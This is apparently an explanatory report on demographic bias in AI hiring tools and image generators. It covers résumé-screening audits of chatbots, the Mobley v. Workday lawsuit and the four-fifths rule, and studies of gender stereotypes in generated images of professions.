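One likely cause is the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. This training rewards answers the developer approves of, and developers often use it to reduce prejudice. Embedding models are instead trained to match related texts. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* describes another audit in which models rated women and people of colour above white men, and suggests that later training may have overcorrected. Gao and colleagues give a similar explanation.

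None of the audits in the table tested the same model before and after this training, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. The apparent trend over time also depends on GPT-3.5, the only early chatbot in the comparison by Gao and colleagues. An and colleagues list GPT-3.5 Turbo among the models that favoured women, while Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men. The two teams may have used different versions, since developers update models under the same name. Differences between the tasks they gave the model could also explain the conflicting results.

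Even studies of the same model version can conflict. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé studies of one version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive bias by sex and race while the other found none.

The job and the prompt also matter. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant lower when the résumé had a male or female name than when it had none. A Claude model scored a well-qualified applicant higher with either kind of name. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) changed the wording of job adverts and had six models rate how interested different job seekers would be. When the adverts contained subtly exclusionary language, the ratings were lowest for Black job seekers, at about 6.8 out of 10, while women and men of the same race differed by at most 0.16 points.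 *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that an audit's design can affect its results about as much as demographic bias does.

The results for Black men conflict less than they appear to in the table. Wilson and Caliskan found Black men at a disadvantage, and so did An and colleagues, who used a different kind of model. A test that compares only Black and white applicants can miss this. If a model scored Black women one point above white women and Black men one point below white men, the average racial gap would be zero. Gao and colleagues report race and sex separately, so their results do not show how the later models treated Black men.

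### When ChatGPT writes the résumé

Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write résumés as well as score them, which revealed a bias that swap tests cannot detect. They gave GPT-4o mini an occupation and a name and asked it for a résumé, producing 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, half with female names. On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience.

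ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and age raised men's scores more than women's. Older men scored highest, but young women scored above young men.

This is compatible with the audits that found women favoured. In those audits, women and men had the same work history, so a model could not give a woman less experience. A woman could therefore have a slight advantage over a man with the same résumé, but still be worse off if ChatGPT writes hers and lists less experience. The higher scores for young women also fit the results of Gao and colleagues, who used entry-level jobs.

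The differences in scores were small. Each extra year of age added about 0.04 points out of 100, so being 1.6 years younger would lower a woman's score by about 0.06 points. Men's scores rose with age by 0.04 points a year more than women's, or 1.2 points over 30 years. The scores also do not show that ChatGPT would rate an older man above an older woman with an identical résumé, because their résumés differed and the analysis controlled for occupation and name but not for everything else ChatGPT had written.

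### How far people follow a biased recommendation

Employers often say that a person makes the final decision. In a 2024 survey cited by Wilson and colleagues, only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. In a 2025 experiment with 528 people in the United States, the researchers tested whether reviewers correct a biased model.

Participants read five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all similarly qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In every remaining round, the participant therefore chose either both white men and one nonwhite man, or one white man and both nonwhite men.

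Without recommendations, participants chose two white candidates in 49% of rounds for high-status jobs and 41% for low-status jobs. Recommendations that treated the groups equally made no significant difference. When the simulated AI recommended only the white candidates for a high-status job, participants chose both of them 90% of the time. When it recommended only the other two, participants chose that pair 91% of the time.

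Participants had to choose three of the four qualified men, so at least one came from the group the AI had not recommended. When the AI recommended only white candidates, each white candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others about 55%, so the 90% is not the chance that a particular candidate got an interview.

The researchers also tested less extreme recommendations, based on the three embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had studied. In the simulation for high-status jobs, those models favoured white over Black candidates 83.5% of the time on average. The résumés may explain part of this preference, because they named the race of Black candidates' student groups but not of white candidates' groups. Participants' choices did not differ significantly from these recommendations.

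This is strong evidence that people rely on a recommendation to choose between similar candidates, but weaker evidence about professional recruiters, who may have more time and who bear the consequences of a bad choice. The candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI. The experiment did not test whether they would pass over a clearly better candidate on its advice.

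Distrusting the AI only partly protected participants from its influence. Those who called its recommendations poor were still 44.6 percentage points less likely to choose two white candidates for a high-status job when it recommended only non-white candidates. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. They were up to 13 points more likely to make choices that went against racial stereotypes, but no individual comparison was statistically significant.

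## The Workday lawsuit and the evidence that is missing from commercial hiring software

Researchers can test a chatbot with invented résumés, but they can rarely test the software that large employers use to sort applicants this way. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in a federal court in California, is the best-known legal challenge to such software. Workday sells programs for managing staff and recruitment. Two thirds of Fortune 500 companies use them, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. The case began in February 2023, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

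### Mobley's claim and Workday's reply

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and that every application failed, although he was qualified. Judge Rita Lin (2024), in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, summarizes some of the rejections he describes. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job much like the one he was already doing there on contract. He applied to Unum at 12:55 a.m. and had a rejection by 1:50 a.m.

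Derek Mobley's résumé lists his 1995 graduation from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and software could use these details as proxies for his race and age. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing staff, which Workday disputes. If they are right, the AI could favour applicants who resemble the current workforce, which is also one possible explanation for the bias in Amazon's recruiting tool.

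Mobley's 100 rejections are weaker evidence than they seem. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who testified that people submitted over 356 million applications through the software in 2024 and employers made over 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each of Mobley's applications independently had that chance of an offer, the probability of 100 rejections would be about 0.04%. But some jobs attract far more applicants than others, and if the chance were 2% per application, the probability would rise to 13%. The outcomes are also not independent, because the applications all came from one man with one work history. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests automation, but the cause could be a simple rule set by the employer, such as requiring a particular licence.

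Workday calls the claims false, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The company says its tools assess qualifications and not protected characteristics, and that its customers decide whom to reject. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) lists the three features in dispute:

- **Candidate Skills Match** compares the skills on a résumé with those in the job advert and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".
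- **Spotlight** measures how well an application fits a vacancy.
- **Fetch** finds past applicants whom a recruiter might want to consider again.

Employers can turn these features on or off.

### The rulings so far

US law prohibits job discrimination by employers and their agents. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor, but in July 2024 Lin ruled that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it the work of rejecting or advancing applicants. The maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable if an employer used it to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet plays no part in the decision.

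Lin described a hypothetical vendor that supplies employers with a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling them what it does. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they would not know about it. Unless the law covers agents, the vendor would not be liable either.

The judge dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but let him pursue a claim of disparate impact, which means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. At this stage, judges assume the allegations are true and decide only whether they make a plausible case.

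In May 2025, Judge Lin let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim against Workday as a group (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The group covers people whose applications Workday's AI has scored, sorted, ranked or screened since September 2020 without recommending them. Lin reasoned that the question of whether the AI disadvantages older applicants has the same answer for all of them. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for this certification a "low bar". The order's only direct effect was to notify people that they could join, and more than 15,000 have done so.

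In March 2026, Lin let the disparate-impact claims proceed but told the plaintiffs to improve their claims under California law, as Mealey's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026) reports. On 22 June she accepted the revised claims. The plaintiffs' allegation that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters was enough to let even applicants who live elsewhere bring claims under California law, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood. She also let a woman who has asthma and has survived cancer argue that the tools inferred ill health from signs such as medical leave. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

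On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action, which now includes sex discrimination claims. On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the group suing over age discrimination. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It adds that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This shows that rejection through Workday's software is not by itself a sign of AI screening, but the AI could still have harmed applicants. People joined the case because employers had rejected them, so their accounts would sound alike in both groups even if the AI had lowered their chances at the 112.

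### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Applicants claiming disparate impact must identify a practice and show that it caused a significant disadvantage for a protected group. They do not have to prove intent to discriminate. In race and sex cases, the employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary, and applicants can answer that a less discriminatory alternative would have worked equally well.

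For the first step, US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines issued in 1978. A selection rate below 0.8 times that of the most successful group is a warning sign. Suppose 200 of 1,000 men advance to an interview and 150 of 1,000 women do:

$$\frac{150/1000}{200/1000} = \frac{15\%}{20\%} = 0.75$$

The ratio is below 0.8, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.004 by Fisher's exact test). If 20 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women had advanced, the ratio would be the same, but the p-value would be about 0.46. Conversely, if 20% of 10,000 men and 17% of 10,000 women advance, the ratio is 0.85, which passes, but chance would almost never produce such a gap.

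Even a reliable ratio of 0.75 does not prove discrimination. The same totals could come from two jobs that each treat women and men alike:

| | Men who advance | Women who advance |
|---|---|---|
| Job A | 150 of 500 (30%) | 75 of 250 (30%) |
| Job B | 50 of 500 (10%) | 75 of 750 (10%) |
| Both jobs | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |

Here women advance less often overall because more of them applied for the job that is harder to get. Pooling can also hide discrimination when one employer's preference for men cancels out another's preference for women.

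Workday says its role can only be judged job by job. Judge Rita Lin reasoned in 2025 that overall statistics can prove a disparate impact even if some employers show none. Comparing applicants within each job and then combining the results can address both points, but that requires detailed records.

### Who holds the data

To test hiring software properly, an outsider needs to know each applicant's demographic group, the job they applied for, the software's rating and the employer's decision. The rating is essential because a low selection rate for women could come from recruiters who ignore the software. Obermeyer and colleagues could separate the health-risk score from doctors' choices because they had data on both.

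Applicants usually cannot tell whether an AI rated them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) let Workday keep its general customer list private, so people who wanted to join the age claim had to enter the names of employers they had applied to. Under a revised court order (2025), an administrator checked those names against Workday's list of customers that had used the AI features.

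The Workday lawsuit has not produced most of the missing data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes an order of 29 May 2026 in which Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the plaintiffs' request for the results of Workday's own bias tests. She found that the results were confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected the test data in order to give legal advice. Workday mentions in a published fact sheet that it tests for bias, but she ruled that referring to the tests outside the lawsuit did not oblige the company to hand over the results.

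The plaintiffs had also asked for applicants' records. Workday stores them, but Beeler found that the company had no legal right to obtain its customers' data on demand. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the records. Beeler did order Workday to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce and related compliance documents, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff. Those documents may show what the company knew about disparities, but they cover only one employer out of more than 11,500.

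In 2025, Lin suggested estimating applicants' ages for the age claim from details such as their graduation year. Workday now says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained contain no ages, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. If this is accurate, nobody has yet calculated a selection rate for the age claim, which 15,000 people have joined.

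### New York City's audit law

New York City has tried to make employers publish the ratio. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires a yearly independent audit of certain automated hiring tools. Employers must post the selection rates and ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and tell applicants that they use such a tool. The law does not require an audit by age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio.

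In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. A company that says its recruiters make the decisions, as Workday says of its customers, may conclude that it has nothing to publish. Employers with poor ratios have the most reason to reach that conclusion, so the published audits are probably not typical.

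Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the city has made little use of them. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of the law's enforcement. The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

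The published ratios can also miss a disadvantage. For tools that give scores, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. But a small scoring penalty widens the gap between groups' success rates, in relative terms, when fewer applicants succeed. A tool can therefore pass the four-fifths rule at the median and fail it among the top 1%, whom the employer interviews.

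### iTutorGroup and the federal retreat

In the clearest US enforcement case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, sued iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC, the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and turned away more than 200 qualified people this way. The case involved neither machine learning nor a ratio. One applicant discovered the rule through what was in effect a swap test on a live system. She applied with her real date of birth and was rejected, then sent the same application with a later date of birth and got an interview.

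In 2023, iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The alleged cause was a deliberately written rule, although the case is sometimes cited as proof that hiring AI discriminates. Such a rule is easy to prove once found. A model that has learned from past decisions to prefer younger applicants contains no such rule, and detecting the bias would take selection data that outsiders lack.

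The EEOC once supported Mobley too, arguing in a 2024 brief that a vendor like Workday could be directly liable for discrimination (Seyfarth, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). But in April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows and to give its enforcement low priority. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close complaints that rested on disparate impact alone.

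The order left the law itself unchanged. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main job discrimination statute in 1991, and applicants can still sue without the EEOC's help. But they now have to gather the statistics themselves, whereas the EEOC can demand records from an employer while it investigates a complaint. Some states have instead strengthened protections. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills.

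## Gender stereotypes in generated images of professions

Most of the image generators that researchers have tested depict professions in line with gender stereotypes, though how strongly they do so depends on the model and the wording of the request. The harm is representational. Pictures that show every surgeon as a man suggest that the profession belongs to one sex, even if nobody loses a job because of them. Image generators are easier to test than commercial hiring software, because anyone can request 100 pictures of a surgeon and count the women, while outsiders rarely get the records they need to test hiring software.

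### How a prompt becomes a picture

Text-to-image models learn from captioned pictures. Stable Diffusion, for example, learned from LAION-5B, a public collection gathered from the web. During training, software gradually adds random noise to each picture, and the model learns to reverse the process. To produce a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and refines it step by step. *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity* explains that the prompt guides each step towards patterns that match it.

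Before Stable Diffusion generates an image, its text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared neutral prompts with masculine and feminine versions of them. The encoder's numbers for the neutral prompts were already closer to one version than to the other, and this imbalance carried through to the finished images.

The prompt "a photo of an engineer" does not mention sex, but most pictures of a face suggest one, and the model can base it only on associations from its training. If 25% of the engineers in the training pictures are women, a model that draws a woman a quarter of the time reproduces its data. But if it always draws the most typical engineer, it produces only men, so its pictures are more skewed than the data.

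### The first audits

In 2023, Bloomberg published Nicoletti and Bass's analysis of Stable Diffusion under the headline "Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse". A more detailed audit from the same year shows that the comparison with the real world is more complicated.

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, prompted OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion for a "photo portrait" of people in 146 professions and compared the results with US labour statistics. The researchers used indirect measures because they did not want to assign a sex or ethnicity to invented faces.

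For the first measure, software wrote a caption for each picture, and the researchers counted words such as "man" and "woman". Of the captions with such words, 38% referred to women for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL·E 2. In the real professions, women made up 47% of workers on average.

For the second measure, the researchers generated 2,040 reference pictures from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, and sorted them into 24 groups by visual similarity. They then counted how many of the profession pictures resembled groups in which "woman" was a common prompt word. The table divides the professions into fifths, from those with the fewest women to those with the most.

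| Women's share of US workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

When professions are divided into fifths by their share of women, DALL·E 2 drew too few women in every fifth, including the one in which 87% of workers are women. This is a general bias towards men rather than an exaggeration of stereotypes, which would produce too few women in male-dominated professions and too many in female-dominated ones. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a weaker bias towards men and came close to the real figures in the professions with the lowest and highest shares of women.

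The figures are approximate because the groups of reference pictures mix several kinds of prompt. The researchers also could not tell whether OpenAI altered their prompts before the model received them.

Racial gaps were also large. In the professions with the highest share of Black workers, 22% of workers are Black, but about 17% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures and 4.5% of DALL·E 2's resembled the groups associated with Black people.

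A team including Srinivasan (2024) tested Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2 and found that all three under-represented women and African Americans. The skews were larger than those in labour statistics or Google's image results.

### Three yardsticks

Luccioni and colleagues compared the gender balance in generated images of professions with that of the actual workforce. Other researchers use an equal split or the training images as the baseline, and this choice can reverse the conclusion about whether a model is biased.

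In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) used the image model FLUX.1-dev to generate 100 corporate portraits of a surgeon, and 33 of them showed women.

- **Equal split:** women are 17 percentage points short of half.
- **Workforce:** the researchers cite a figure of 17% for women among UK surgeons, so the model drew women 16 points more often than they occur in that workforce. Another country's figures would give a different gap.
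- **Training pictures:** if women made up 40% of the surgeons in FLUX's training data, the model made the skew worse by 7 points. If they made up 20%, it reduced the skew by 13 points. Both percentages are invented, because outsiders would need the training pictures to find the real one.

The equal split is the easiest to apply, since it requires no outside data. Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, use it in a measure called mean absolute deviation:

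$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \left|P(x) - 0.5\right|$$

Here *X* is the set of prompts and *P*(*x*) is, for example, the share of women in the pictures for prompt *x*. The result is 0 if every prompt produces equal numbers of women and men, and 0.5 if every prompt produces only one sex. With 100 pictures per prompt, the score would be about 0.04 if the sex of each person were random, with equal odds.

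A generator that exactly matched the US workforce would score at least 0.25 on the professions that Luccioni and colleagues used, so it would look heavily biased by this measure. The measure also doesn't account for which gender is overrepresented in each profession, so a model that draws only men gets the same 0.5 as one that draws every surgeon as a man and every nurse as a woman.

A careers office may want generated images to show equal numbers of men and women because it hopes to change who applies, while someone illustrating a report on today's hospitals may want the actual proportions. Computer scientists usually use "bias amplification" to mean that a model adds to the skew in its training images, so detecting it requires comparing the model's output with those images.

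### The mismatch between captions and prompts

Comparing a model's output with its training images is difficult even when those images are public. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) argue in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* that much of Stable Diffusion's apparent amplification of gender bias comes from an unfair comparison.

They chose 62 occupations and generated 500 pictures of each with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then took 500 training pictures per occupation whose captions mentioned it. Software classified the apparent sex of each face. They defined amplification as

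$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* the percentage in the training pictures. For engineers, *G* was 10 and *T* was 25, so amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

However, 59.5% of the training captions mentioned the person's sex, while the prompts never did. People also tend to mention sex when it is unexpected. In the training data, captions stated it for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics, compared with 30% of the pictures of male mechanics.

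Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pictures of mechanics show women. At the rates above, removing every picture whose caption mentions sex would leave 64 pictures of women and 560 of men, lowering the share of women from 20% to about 10%. A model that learned what plain "mechanic" looks like from the remaining pictures would draw women about 10% of the time. A researcher who compared that with the 20% in the full set would conclude that the model had amplified the bias.

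Among the training pictures of engineers, women appeared in 40% of those with captions that mentioned sex and in 10% of the rest. Women also appeared in exactly 10% of the pictures of engineers that the model generated.

Captions also contain other details that prompts lack. Many training captions with the word "president" refer to the head of a company or a club, but for the "president" prompt the model usually depicted a national leader, often of the United States. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also searched for the captions worded most like each prompt. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

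| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that do not mention sex | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that do not mention sex | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

With the best-matched captions, about a third of the original amplification remained. The amplification was no longer significantly different from zero for two of the four prompts, but it was still 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of" an occupation.

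The last row is a less demanding test than it seems because some captions state the person's sex, so the model does not have to infer it. The model drew the stated sex 98% of the time. When Seshadri and colleagues used only captions that did not mention sex, amplification was still small, at 2.05 points.

The study has two other weaknesses. It left out occupations in which the majority sex differed between the training images and the generated ones. It also could not isolate the effect of the text encoder, because the encoder's training data are not public. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) considers the training baseline so hard to estimate that it measures only how Stable Diffusion's images of lawyers change with the generation settings.

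The argument explains where the skew comes from but does not make it harmless, since someone who types "engineer" still gets women in only 10% of pictures. It also suggests that developers need to pay as much attention to the captions as to the pictures.

Some models amplify a bias in their data. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) shows one way this can happen in a different kind of model, a network trained to judge whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but the people who labelled them chose "sad" 53% of the time, and the network trained on their labels chose it 65% of the time.

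The researchers then repeated the training with artificial labels. When the labels were accurate apart from a 3-point tilt towards "sad", the network's answers had the same 3-point tilt. When the labels were random with the same tilt, it labelled every set "sad". If the input doesn't help predict the answer, always giving the more common answer produces the fewest mistakes.

A prompt that doesn't specify sex is like the random labels, because nothing in it indicates whether the engineer is a woman. The comparison is imperfect, because an image generator starts from different noise each time and can produce varied pictures, while the network had to give one answer. But some newer generators almost always depict the more common sex.

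### Six open models and five hospital jobs

Vandewiele and colleagues tested FLUX.1-dev and five other open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Because the researchers ran the models themselves, they could rule out hidden changes to their prompts. Five of the six were among the highest-ranked open models in September 2025, and the sixth was the older Stable Diffusion XL.

The researchers asked for portraits of a cardiologist, a hospital director, a nurse, a paramedic and a surgeon. Each request used either no adjective or one of four: "neutral", "aesthetic", "beautiful" and "corporate". They generated 100 pictures per combination, 15,000 in total, and classified them by eye. The table gives the share of women, calculated from the published counts and averaged over the five wordings.

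| Model | Cardiologist | Director | Paramedic | Surgeon | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 100% |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 7% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| HiDream-I1-dev | 6% | 57% | 7% | 0% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 7% | 18% | 37% | 3% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8% | 15% | about 33% | 8% | 100% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 27% | 83% | 91% | 77% | 100% |

None of the 3,000 pictures of nurses showed a man. Women made up a smaller share of surgeons in five models' pictures than the 17% cited for the UK, and three of those models drew no women in 500 pictures each. These are the study's strongest signs of exaggeration, because the pictures are further from an equal split than the workforce is.

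FLUX generated mostly images of women for every job except cardiologist, so the usual explanation, a general tilt towards men, cannot account for its results. The only stereotype common to all six models, including FLUX, was that nurses are women.

Adding a single adjective could change the result more than switching models. The next table shows the share of women for four of the more sensitive combinations.

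| Model and job | No adjective | Neutral | Aesthetic | Beautiful | Corporate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, surgeon | 83% | 83% | 93% | 95% | 33% |
| HiDream-I1-dev, director | 28% | 54% | 43% | 85% | 75% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, director | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 7% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, paramedic | 18% | 30% | 31% | 80% | 28% |

Adding "beautiful" to the prompt did not lower the share of women for any model or job. When nurses are excluded, it raised the share in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and job and left it unchanged in the other six. This is strong evidence that the models associate the word with women.

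Vandewiele and colleagues also conclude that "corporate" favours men, but their counts support this mainly for FLUX, and the word's effect seems to depend on the model. Adding "corporate" to the prompt lowered the share of women in FLUX's images for all four jobs other than nurse. In Stable Diffusion XL it raised the share for all four, and in HiDream it raised the share of women among directors from 28% to 75%.

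Qwen-Image hardly responded to any adjective. Its directors and surgeons were men in all 1,000 pictures.

### Why an even total can hide a stereotype

*BiasIG* (2026) tested eight open models and found that all except the oldest, Stable Diffusion 1.5, were relatively balanced by sex but much less balanced by race. Stable Diffusion XL was among the models relatively balanced by sex, but in the hospital test it depicted 97% of surgeons as men and every nurse as a woman.

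Both results could be correct if a benchmark combines prompts whose opposite skews cancel out. For example, a model that draws only male surgeons and only female nurses produces equal numbers of men and women overall if it receives both prompts equally often. Pooled hiring figures can hide employers' opposite preferences in the same way.

*The Digital Mirror* (Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala, 2025) compared how two commercial image generators depict occupations chosen from Finnish employment statistics. The sample included similar numbers of occupations at each level of female representation, from under 10% to over 90%, so a generator that matched the workforce would draw women roughly half the time. In pictures from spring 2024, women made up 153 of the 291 people that Ideogram drew (53%), but only 39 of DALL·E 3's 311 (13%).

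### The same job in nine languages

Most audits use English prompts, but the prompt's language can change who appears in the image. Friedrich and colleagues tested five models in nine languages, with 150 occupations and 20 adjectives such as "ambitious". They generated more than 1.8 million portraits and used software to classify the apparent sex of each face. In one example, the same model, starting from the same noise, produced pictures for the English prompt "doctor" and the German "Doktor" that were almost identical except for the person's sex.

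Grammar makes these comparisons difficult. In German, French, Spanish, Italian and Arabic, the masculine form of a job title can mean either a man or a person of unspecified sex, so an image of a man matches one of two legitimate readings of "Doktor". The researchers therefore also used prompts that described the job without naming it, such as a person who manages other people's finances for a living, and German forms with an asterisk that cover both sexes.

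According to the Technical University of Munich's press release *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes* (2025), masculine job titles produced the strongest skews. "Accountant", for example, produced mostly white men. Neutral wording reduced the skew only slightly and made the pictures match the prompts less well. Explicitly feminine titles produced almost only women.

Grammar explains only part of the gender bias in these images. The bias was substantially larger with Spanish prompts than with French ones, although both languages mark gender in job titles in the same way. The researchers found no clear link between a language's grammar and the size of the bias.

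TUM also says that the models amplify stereotypes. The benchmark measures how far the pictures are from an equal gender split, so researchers can use it to compare languages but not to tell whether the pictures are more skewed than the workforce or the training pictures.

### A "person" and a "competent person"

Women and men are unevenly represented across professions, which complicates any comparison between generated images and the real world. *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* (Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) avoided this problem by leaving professions out of the prompts and requesting a "color portrait photograph" of a person, a competent person or a warm person. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out striking results afterwards.

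The study covered 1,344 pictures from DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL, made in two rounds in March and April 2025. The table shows the share of women in the 576 pictures whose prompts did not specify sex, with 64 pictures in each cell.

| Prompt | DALL·E 3 | Midjourney 6.1 | Stable Diffusion XL | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 48% | 84% | 88% | 73% |
| Warm person | 45% | 88% | 81% | 71% |
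| Competent person | 28% | 42% | 0% | 23% |

The researchers expected more men than women for "person" but found more women. They also expected "warm" to increase the share of women, but it made no significant difference. Only their prediction for "competent" was correct. Adding that word raised the share of men from 27% to 77%. The paper describes a man as 9.03 times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the share of men rose by a factor of 2.9.

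The effect of adding "competent" to the prompt "person" differed greatly between platforms. Stable Diffusion XL went from 56 women in 64 pictures to none. DALL·E 3 went from an almost equal split to 28% women, but this drop is less certain (p of about 0.03 by Fisher's exact test). Midjourney's 42% for "competent person" is not significantly different from an equal split, but it is half the platform's 84% for "person".

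Across all three prompts, 56% of the people were women. Stable Diffusion XL's total was also 56%, but it drew no women when the prompt asked for competence. These results complicate the claim that image generators simply leave women out. Adding more women to all of the model's pictures would not fix their absence from the competence images, and would make the surplus for "person" larger.

The surplus of women has no confirmed explanation. Weinmann and colleagues suggest it may be a side effect of companies' attempts to reduce bias, and mention measures OpenAI announced in 2022. But OpenAI's DALL·E 3 was the system without a surplus. They also suggest the models may associate colourful portraits with women, which would make the result specific to the prompt.

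The wording may have weakened the test of warmth too, because some models may have responded to "warm person" with an image of someone dressed for cold weather. Each row of the table is based on a single phrase, and small changes in phrasing can reverse a result. Seshadri and colleagues found that "a portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

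The models in these 2026 publications all predate 2026, so the results describe systems that newer ones may have replaced.

### Smiles, tilted heads and smaller faces

Image generators can show women as often as men and still portray them differently, in stereotyped ways. Weinmann and colleagues call this presentational bias and tested for it in 768 generated images whose prompts specified either a man or a woman. They measured three features that earlier research links to low status or to attention to the body instead of the mind.

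| | Women | Men | Platforms with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the picture taken up by the face | 10% | 13% | DALL·E 3, Midjourney |
| Sideways tilt of the head | 7.7° | 5.6° | DALL·E 3, Stable Diffusion XL |
| Curve of the lips when smiling | 16.6° | 14.0° | DALL·E 3, Stable Diffusion XL |

The differences were modest, and only DALL·E 3 showed all three. The difference in head tilt was small for Stable Diffusion XL (p = 0.033), so it could more easily be due to chance than the other differences.

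The smile result is less secure than the preregistration suggests. The researchers had planned to count who smiled, but smiling barely varied within each platform. Everyone smiled in DALL·E 3's pictures, as did 97% of people in Stable Diffusion XL's, while only two people smiled in Midjourney's. After seeing the pictures, the researchers switched to measuring the curve of the lips.

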